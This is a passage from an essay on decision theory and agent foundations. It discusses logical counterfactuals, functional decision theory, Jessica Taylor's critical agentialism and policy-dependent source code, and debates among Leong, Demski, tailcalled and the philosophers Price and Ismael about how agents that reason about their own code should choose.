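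Other philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are possible. *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation* (Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska, 2020) extends the counterfactual theory to pure mathematics. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) uses impossible worlds to allow mathematical facts in explanations. Jaakko Kuorikoski argues that if explaining something means tracing objective dependence, there are no mathematical explanations.

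Baron and colleagues say that what to hold fixed also depends on the context and on our reasons for asking. One could take this further and let the answer depend on what each person considers possible. Kasirzadeh objects that the same explanation could then be correct for one person and incorrect for another. The objection is weaker against a theory of choice, which has to guide only the agent who is choosing.

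This method has a more serious problem when a program uses it. Baron and colleagues assume that their counterfactuals are true and look for a procedure that gives the right answers. They can do this because biologists have already given them the explanation. A program would need the procedure because it doesn't already know the right answer.

### When two programs count as one

Even with a rule for what to hold fixed, a functional agent would need to know which other systems run its computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that may differ in design but give the same answer to the same sum. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color. So the theory needs a test that distinguishes a shared computation from a coincidental similarity.

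Requiring identical code is too strict, because it would exclude a copy with one renamed variable. We could instead require that the two programs give the same output for every possible input. No program can check this for all pairs of programs, and the requirement is still too strict. Suppose somebody edits the second copy in our prisoner's dilemma so that it plays a different opening move in chess. The two programs no longer compute the same function, but the edit does not affect whether they cooperate.

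A test that requires two programs only to give the same output for the present input is too loose. A one-line program that always returns "cooperate" would pass whenever our program cooperates. If our program treats the one-line program as a copy of itself, it calculates that defecting would yield 1, when defecting would actually yield 5.

William MacAskill, another critic, describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He argues that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to the foreigners, and that there may be no fact that settles it. If so, there may also be no fact about what a functional agent should do when it plays against such a program. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of their theory needs an account of when algorithms are similar, and they leave it to future work.

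### Correspondences an agent can use

A recent proposal called pragmatic FDT avoids both logical counterfactuals and the question of when two algorithms are the same. The agent starts with the act that causal decision theory recommends and its expected payoff. It then looks for correspondences between its own decision process and other processes. For each one, it works out which act would have the highest expected payoff if the other process changed in step with its own, allowing for the chance that the correspondence isn't real. If the best of these acts has a higher expected payoff than the causal one, the agent switches to it.

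A correspondence is a way of translating between two programs. If f is the agent's program, g is the other program and φ translates from the agent's inputs and outputs to the other program's, the requirement is that

g(x) = φ(f(φ⁻¹(x)))

We can predict g by translating its input into the agent's terms, running f, and translating the result back. The foreign calculator meets this condition because the translation only has to flip the sign of the answer. The translation doesn't have to cover every input, so it doesn't matter if two programs play chess differently.

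The agent can look for correspondences by comparing code, testing many inputs for one on which the programs disagree, or checking a predictor's record. A gene that is merely correlated with taking both boxes doesn't correspond to anything the agent does, because the gene doesn't change with the decision. In that case, the agent follows causal decision theory.

In our prisoner's dilemma, suppose the program assigns probability p to the other player being a copy of it and 1 − p to the other player being a different program that defects. Defecting is worth 1 either way, and cooperating is worth 3p on average, so the program cooperates if p is more than one third.

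This proposal is practical in many cases and deals well with MacAskill's calculators, but it still relies on a logical counterfactual, because the agent evaluates a choice by supposing that the other process would have changed too. Testing many inputs shows that the two programs agree as the input varies, but the agent wants to know what would happen if the input stayed the same and the output were different. The proposal doesn't explain how to infer the second from the first. It avoids contradictions by fixing in advance what counts as a correspondence, so that the agent never follows a false supposition far enough to reach one.

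The proposal also accepts that agents who are better at finding correspondences may be right to choose differently from other agents. That is reasonable as advice, since an agent can't use a correspondence it hasn't found. But whether the other player would have defected doesn't seem to depend on how hard our program searched for one.

### What the agent contributes

The agent's point of view gives a reason to cut the graph at the computation. When our program deliberates, it settles what this computation returns for this input. It can't settle what only one of the machines does, because both machines go through the same steps, which contain no information about which machine is running them. Ismael and Price hold that a deliberator's judgement "this is what I do" makes itself true. A program's conclusion that it returns "cooperate" likewise makes itself true wherever the program runs. Against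 an exact copy, this is enough to derive payoffs of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

Intervening on the output of a computation doesn't settle what to hold fixed. Price's deliberators hold fixed whatever they know or could find out before choosing, but functional decision theory can't use that rule. The blackmailed agent knows that it has received a threat, and Schwarz's unhappy son knows that he exists, yet the theory lets both facts vary with the output. An agent who followed Price's rule would hold the threat fixed and pay the blackmailer.

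The agent also can't find the missing arrows by examining its own deliberation. Suppose our program plays one game against an exact copy of itself and another against the one-line program that always cooperates. In both games, it has the same options and payoffs, and it doesn't know its own output until it finishes. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates in both games. But defecting would have earned 1 against the copy and 5 against the one-line program, and the difference comes only from the other player's code.

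Treating the output as one's own to choose identifies the node to cut, but it doesn't determine the arrows leading from that node. When the world contains the program itself, as with an exact copy or the world program that pays for the two bills, we can read those arrows off the code. We can't do this for a predictor that contains no copy of the program and instead proves something general about it. To draw an arrow to its prediction, we must already know how its proof would have gone if the program had returned something else.

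## Decision theories built from the agent's point of view

In functional decision theory, one starts with a description of the world, finds the agent's computation in it, and works out what else depends on that computation. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, has tried the opposite order. In online posts, she assumes an agent that observes and acts, defines consequences in terms of what that agent can do, and defines physics in terms of those consequences. She calls this view critical agentialism.

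The view is "critical" because it treats every belief as a conjecture that may turn out to be incoherent or to conflict with observation. Taylor says this is in the spirit of critical rationalism, Karl Popper's philosophy of science, which requires theories to be falsifiable by some possible observation. She preferred "agential" to "subjective" because a subject may observe without being able to act. Price puts the same distinction to Ismael, separating mere spectators, "self-referential or not", from genuine players. But Taylor assumes the ability to act, whereas Ismael tries to build it up in stages from physics.

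### Laws an agent can break

Suppose somebody tells an agent, "You will take the ten." The agent can make the statement false by taking the five, so Taylor doesn't count it as a law for that agent, even if it turns out to be true. The same goes for "You will take whichever bill this function picks" if the agent can compute the function first and then take the other bill.

The belief "If you take the ten, you will see $10 in your hand" is different because the agent can choose whether to test it, but not how the test comes out. Taylor starts from beliefs of this kind about what an agent's actions lead to.

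Ismael stresses that an agent's prediction "this is what I do" comes true when the agent settles on it. In her causal diagram of the situation, some influences on the act, such as hunger or weakness of will, bypass the decision. The rest of the agent's history affects the act only through the decision, so once the agent has decided, evidence from that part of the history provides no more information about what the agent will do.

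Taylor extends her starting point to causes in general. "If the match is struck, it will light" is falsifiable for an agent who can strike the match, but not for one who can't reach it. So the content of a causal claim depends on what somebody could do, much as it does in Menzies and Price's theory. Woodward's objection that causes would exist even if nobody could exploit them therefore applies here too. Taylor applies her view even to gravity. In her example, an agent can choose the height from which an object falls and then read a printout of its position at each millisecond. This agent can falsify a law about falls in that apparatus, but not a law about gravity everywhere.

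The agent can also ask whether it is running on a certain computer, C. Under Taylor's test, the agent "effectively runs on" C if no policy it might adopt would lead it, at any moment, to observe or do something that C does not. The agent can effectively run on several computers at once, so exact copies need no special treatment.

Taylor argues that the agent cannot create a contradiction by simulating C and then doing the opposite. Simulating C's first thousand steps takes at least a thousand steps, so the agent finds out what C did only after doing it. A faster computer could finish the simulation first and report the result, but its report would be one of C's inputs, so the computer would need the report before it could work out what C will do. The predictor in Ismael's box of lights example has the same difficulty.

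This reply covers only step-by-step simulation. An agent can also learn what it will do from a short proof, as happened with the agents whose own reasoning led them to take the five.

### The two bills from the inside

Under Taylor's subjective implication decision theory, an agent should choose the policy with the highest reward according to its beliefs about what its acts imply. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes that taking the five will bring a reward of 5 and taking the ten will bring 10, so it takes the ten. Both beliefs follow from the description of the problem, and both are falsifiable as long as both acts are possible.

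The harder version treats the agent as part of the physical world. The agent now believes three things:

1. If I select a bill, then C selects that bill, because I run on C.
2. If C selects a bill, then C's machinery picks it up shortly afterwards.
3. The reward equals the value of the bill picked up.

Together these again imply 5 for the five and 10 for the ten.

The distinction between "my action" and "C's action" matters more when C has a twin, a second computer C′ with the same starting state and inputs. Suppose the agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. Causal decision theory intervenes on C alone, so it defects. Taylor's agent reasons that C′ does whatever C does and that C does whatever the agent does. It expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. By similar reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

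Taylor objects to intervening on C because it means supposing something physically impossible. In a comment on Leong's *$1000 USD prize* (2022), she imagines a demon that searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. Violations never happen, so the demon should not affect anyone's choice. But a causal agent that imagines C violating its own physical laws must also imagine the demon detecting the violation and destroying the universe.

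The theory differs from functional decision theory in the case of the homeowner and the termites. Given the letter, "if I pay, I have no termites" follows from the predictor's honesty and accuracy, so Taylor's agent pays, as an evidential agent would. Taylor came to think her theory was very similar to evidential decision theory.

It also gives inconsistent advice in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor flips a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it expected the agent to pay on heads. An agent that chooses before the flip expects an average of $499,995 from a policy of paying and nothing from refusing, so it chooses to pay. An agent that has already seen heads expects to lose $10 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. Taylor suspected that the fault lies in treating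 an agent as a single self with one sequence of observations, but had not worked out an alternative.

The five-and-ten problem is also less settled than it looks. Taylor added a note to her post saying that the theory is so close to proof-based decision theory that it is vulnerable to spurious proofs by default and needs something like the chicken rule. A belief such as "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is falsifiable, but an agent that holds it takes the five and so never tests it. Describing the problem from the agent's point of view gives the right conditionals to an agent that doesn't yet know its choice, but it doesn't prevent the agent from knowing its choice.

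### What the robot could have done

Taylor uses another example to argue that we should stop looking for logical counterfactuals altogether. A robot learns that its source code is A. It feels free to take either action X or action Y, and takes X. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. The robot would like to agree with its earlier self that it could have taken Y. But in a world where it had the same code and took Y, A would have to return Y on those observations, even though A actually returns X.

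Her first solution, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there are only the acts the robot takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before it acts, the robot is unsure what it will do, and it can choose using material implications such as "if I take Y, I will get $10." Afterwards, it knows that it took X, so every implication that begins "if I take Y" is trivially true and no longer useful.

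This is close to Ismael's use of hypotheticals in place of counterfactuals, but in Taylor's version, which acts are possible depends on how much the reasoner has computed. Suppose a faster machine finishes simulating A while the robot is still deliberating. For the robot, both acts are open, and "if I take Y, I will get $10" may be an informative belief. For the faster machine, only X is possible, so it can't use such implications to judge whether the robot is choosing well. Taylor considers this relativism the view's main problem because it prevents agents with different computing power from assessing one another's choices.

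One commenter answered that there is no serious relativism, because the agent that knows more is more right. That is a fair reply about what the robot will do. But by learning more, the faster machine has lost the ability to compare X with Y, which the robot still had. By contrast, a person who knows which of two jobs a friend chose can still think the other would have been better.

Demski, who also commented, thought material implication was the wrong tool even for a nonrealist, and that conditional probability would be better. It would be treated as basic rather than defined as a ratio of two probabilities, so that it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. Demski credits this idea to Hájek and claims that an agent using it could handle the problems of the two bills and the troll under the bridge. The agent would still need some source for these conditional probabilities,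 as it would for Demski's separate counterfactual beliefs.

### Different choice, different code

By the time Taylor wrote about the robot, she had come to prefer a second answer, policy-dependent source code. The same code can't produce two different policies. So if the robot's policy had been to take Y after reading that its code was A, its code would have been something else, say B. It would then have read "B" instead of "A", and its next action would have depended on its policy for reading "B".

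On this view, the robot's mistake was trying to vary its act while holding fixed what it had read about itself. Taylor traces the mistake to the ordinary assumption that what an agent observes can depend only on its earlier acts. If she is right, what the robot reads about its code depends on its whole policy, including what it does after reading. The alternative world is consistent, so the robot can reason about it without reaching a contradiction. Spurious proofs also no longer mislead the robot. They work by showing that code A returns X, but a robot that supposes it takes Y also supposes that its code isn't A. Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

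The drawback is that the past varies with the act. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this and says that the differences will trace back to something, perhaps other initial conditions, other random events or even other laws of physics. Price's deliberators, by contrast, hold the past fixed while they choose.

The view also doesn't determine what B is. One reader proposed the smallest possible change, a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to apply her idea, but somebody would still have had to write the altered program. A troll could also punish exactly this kind of special case. Taylor admits that the choice of code is underdetermined, but she thinks it makes no difference in most decision problems.

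Demski questioned whether the view avoids commitments about counterfactuals. A policy assigns an act to every possible observation, including those the agent never makes. If a coin has landed heads, we can still ask what the policy returns for tails, and the answer is neither trivial, as a material implication would be, nor undefined, as an ordinary conditional probability would be. Taylor replied that this is only a fact of logic. Anyone can compute what a program returns for an input it never receives, and this doesn't require any mathematics to be different.

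### The lucky exception

Demski's main objection was that consistent worlds may be the wrong ones to consider. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path worth 10 and a right path worth 5. It has learned these values and goes left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has seen. The worlds that produce such code may be very unlike ours, and going right may be worth much more in them.

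Taylor had mentioned selves with a special exception built in. Demski supposes that the exception for each number N is to go right if at least N turns have passed and the agent has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If the worlds that produce these selves also vary wildly, and a tenth of them are far better than anything available in the real world, then by about N = 10 the agent will probably find a self with such an exception that lives in one of the better worlds.

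Once the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, the lucky self would go right, so going right seems to the agent like evidence that it is in the lucky self's world. The agent goes right until the share of left turns falls back to 90%, then goes left again, and repeats this forever. It averages 9.50 a turn when it could get 10. Demski writes that the agent copies the lucky self because "anything else would prove the real agent unlucky, which would be sad." Demski added that this was a loose sketch and that a real agent of this type might not reason this way.

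Taylor replied that the rival view requires something stranger. Suppose an agent is built to maximise some quantity, and going left increases that quantity, but the agent goes right. Either going right maximises the quantity after all, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual that keeps the agent's code fixed requires the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. She also argued that a utility function is only a way of making sense of a policy, so an agent that thinks it is maximising one quantity is wrong about its utility function if its policy doesn't maximise that quantity.

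This makes the imagined agent easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the imagined agent's luck should matter to the real one. Taylor compared the problem to the gene that causes both smoking and cancer, and expected her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. Demski found her idea more plausible after the exchange, but still thought it would fail on the problem.

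The agent on the two paths could reason like Price's woman, for whom it makes no sense to choose a doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin. The lucky self goes right because of a built-in rule, but this agent would go right in order to be lucky, so going right is poor evidence that it has the lucky self's code. A policy specifies what an agent does but not why, so the two are the same in an account that varies only the policy. To vary the reasons as well, Taylor would need to say more about which code the agent should imagine.

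### Justifying counterfactuals with counterfactuals

Leong, who proposed that agents forget facts about themselves, shares Taylor's doubts about logical counterfactuals and agrees that her second answer is promising, but asks what could justify it or any other method. To approach this, Leong asks why we don't construct crazy counterfactuals. Leong could have believed, for example, that publishing a post would make the world explode. The natural answer, that agents with such beliefs would do badly, already relies on counterfactuals, because it requires us to imagine agents with different beliefs and compare how they would do in various possible worlds.

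Asking which worlds we should count as possible doesn't help, because we judge any answer by the worlds we already think possible. Suppose an agent recognises only two possible worlds, ours and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We expect it to do badly, judging by our own list of possible worlds, but if it judges by its list, it will usually find that agents who use that list choose best.

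In *$1000 USD prize*, Leong turns this into a dilemma. Leong rejects as absurd Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. If they are an unavoidable part of how we make sense of things, we can study them only by using them. If they are a tool we happened to adopt, we can defend it only by imagining that we adopted other tools in other circumstances. Either way, we need the concept of a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals. Leong offered the prize money for the best post that engaged with this claim.

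Leong's philosophical model is Kant, who thought that some features of experience, such as space and time, come from the way we interpret the world and that we can't step outside them. Kant held that we know space and time independently of experience, but Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to revise their understanding of both. So Leong prefers a starting point that we can revise later, even if we have to use it to judge the revisions.

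A footnote to the prize post raises the reply that defending a concept can require using it even when understanding it does not. One could manipulate symbols by rules without having the concept of a counterfactual. Leong answers that we then couldn't understand what we were doing, or even state the rule "if given this string, do that". This answer is weak, because that rule is an ordinary conditional instruction of the kind a thermostat can follow.

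The example of the two bills shows why the argument about justification is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent believes it would get nothing if it took the ten. When it compares itself with an agent that takes the ten, it may conclude that the other agent would do worse. Its standard for judging counterfactuals then supports the mistaken counterfactual that produced the standard. Only someone with different counterfactuals, or actually taking the ten, can correct the mistake.

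In a long exchange under the prize post, Leong argued that Taylor's view doesn't avoid the circle, even though she starts with acts and tests instead of possible worlds. Someone who drops two weights and sees them land together has falsified a theory by running an experiment, but calling a theory falsifiable is a claim about experiments nobody has run. Leong therefore thinks Taylor needs counterfactuals, not agency. We must be able to say "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", but we needn't add that we could have run it.

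Taylor thought the two were much the same. Two theories disagree about a swan in a distant lake only if they make different predictions in some possible situation, and finding that situation means choosing where to look. She may well be right that people normally learn about such disagreements by acting. But in saying so she concedes Leong's main point, since a test that nobody carries out is already counterfactual.

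### Selection in place of justification

The prize went to the LessWrong writer tailcalled. *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (tailcalled, 2022) argues that we made counterfactuals up, but that causation is real and explains why we did.

The argument that causation is real starts from entropy. Although the laws of physics work in both directions, hardly any final state would lead back to a low-entropy beginning if the universe started there and ran backward. The only way tailcalled sees to get such a state is to start with low entropy and run forward. In the comments, tailcalled adds that when the same complex pattern turns up twice in our world, the two instances usually have a common source. In a world that ran the other way, identical patterns could arise separately and then merge into one.

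Price would agree that history looks different forwards and backwards. But which end we call the start doesn't change the entropy at either end, so entropy alone doesn't show that one end produced the other.

The second part of the argument, about agents, compares two programs that someone could deploy in the world. They behave identically, except that one follows causal decision theory in some situations where the other doesn't. Causal decision theory picks the act with the best expected results, so deploying the first program has better expected results. Evolution was in effect the same comparison, since organisms with slightly different DNA reproduced at different rates. This lets tailcalled replace the claim that agents *should* reason causally with the claim that agents who did so became common.

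This resembles Price's later project of explaining how creatures like us came to think in causal terms. It also fits Ismael's view that "cause" depends on its users only pragmatically. tailcalled concedes that some circularity may return, because it is natural to add that those agents became common *because* they reasoned causally. A commenter objects more strongly that any verdict on which decision theory does better already presupposes a decision theory.

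When a program reasons about its own output, the argument's assumptions matter more than its circularity. The argument assumes that the designer cares about the consequences of deploying the program, that the program has unlimited computing power, and that it affects the world only through its output. tailcalled calls none of these assumptions realistic. The third fails if the code is in a public repository, because other agents can read it and predict what the program will do, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. tailcalled agrees that causal decision theory fails in such cases and that selection would probably favour some variant of it. So the argument explains why we have counterfactuals about matches and ice cubes, which our ancestors could learn about by acting, but it doesn't show which variant to use when others can read the code.

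Leong returned to the problem a few months later in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), which discusses an argument by the researcher Stephen Casper. Casper thinks that decision theory is about which source code to run. He imagines an agent outside the universe that uses causal decision theory to choose code for an agent inside it, and argues that this code should follow functional decision theory. Leong questioned why we should trust causal decision theory's recommendation if the theory was a mistake.

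Leong's answer is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. We have to start reasoning somewhere, and we can drop our starting point if it leads us to something better. That seems reasonable, but the argument works only because Casper's outside agent chooses among different programs, each of which is possible. The agent inside still has to evaluate its own options once it is running, and the functional theory chosen for it lacks an account of logical counterfactuals.

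### Debts and parallels

None of these writers seems to have got the idea from Price or Ismael. Taylor credits critical rationalism. She compares her view at length with Gary Drescher's, which defines a "choice machine" from the outside, by whether its acts make sense as means to its goals. When a commenter pressed her on whether there is a view from nowhere, she referred to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Brian Cantwell Smith. Leong names Kant and Lewis, and cites an essay by Yudkowsky for circular justification. The prize post invited reviews of the philosophical literature and said that philosophers might already have explored the topic, which suggests that Leong didn't have Price's work in mind. tailcalled's account of counterfactuals comes from Pearl.

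Pearl is also the main source the two groups share. Ismael drew on Pearl's work for her account of causal direction, and Taylor quotes Drescher's remark that "Pearl's formalism models free will rather than mechanical choice." Although the two lines of thought developed separately, they drew partly on the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the agent's point of view than it would otherwise be.

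Demski's comment has one indirect connection to Price through Hájek, whom Demski mentions for his work on conditional probability. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2015) lists Price among his opponents in the dispute over whether deliberation crowds out prediction. Demski's comment doesn't concern that dispute.

Ismael's *The Open Universe* doesn't cite any work from agent foundations either. It cites Price's 2012 paper on causation and chance and his two papers with Liu in a single note on the logic of predicting one's own decisions. Yet Ismael writes that people trying to program an artificial general intelligence have "unavoidably encountered" self-reference, because some of what happens in the world is what the computer does. She uses this remark to introduce her example of a computer that can't answer "no".

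Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty from the programmer's perspective. They write that most theories of rational agency are "dualistic", meaning that the agent is outside its environment, larger than it, and made of different stuff. Such an agent doesn't need to reason about itself. Ismael likewise wants to abandon the fiction that we are outside the world.

Ismael differs from Demski and Garrabrant on what makes self-reference a problem. She says that a designer who wants a passive store of knowledge will try to suppress self-reference, but that a system built to act can use it by anticipating the effects of its own beliefs. Her examples are acts that the agent is still considering and may well perform. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with a system that must also evaluate the acts it will not perform, when it may already be able to prove which ones those are.
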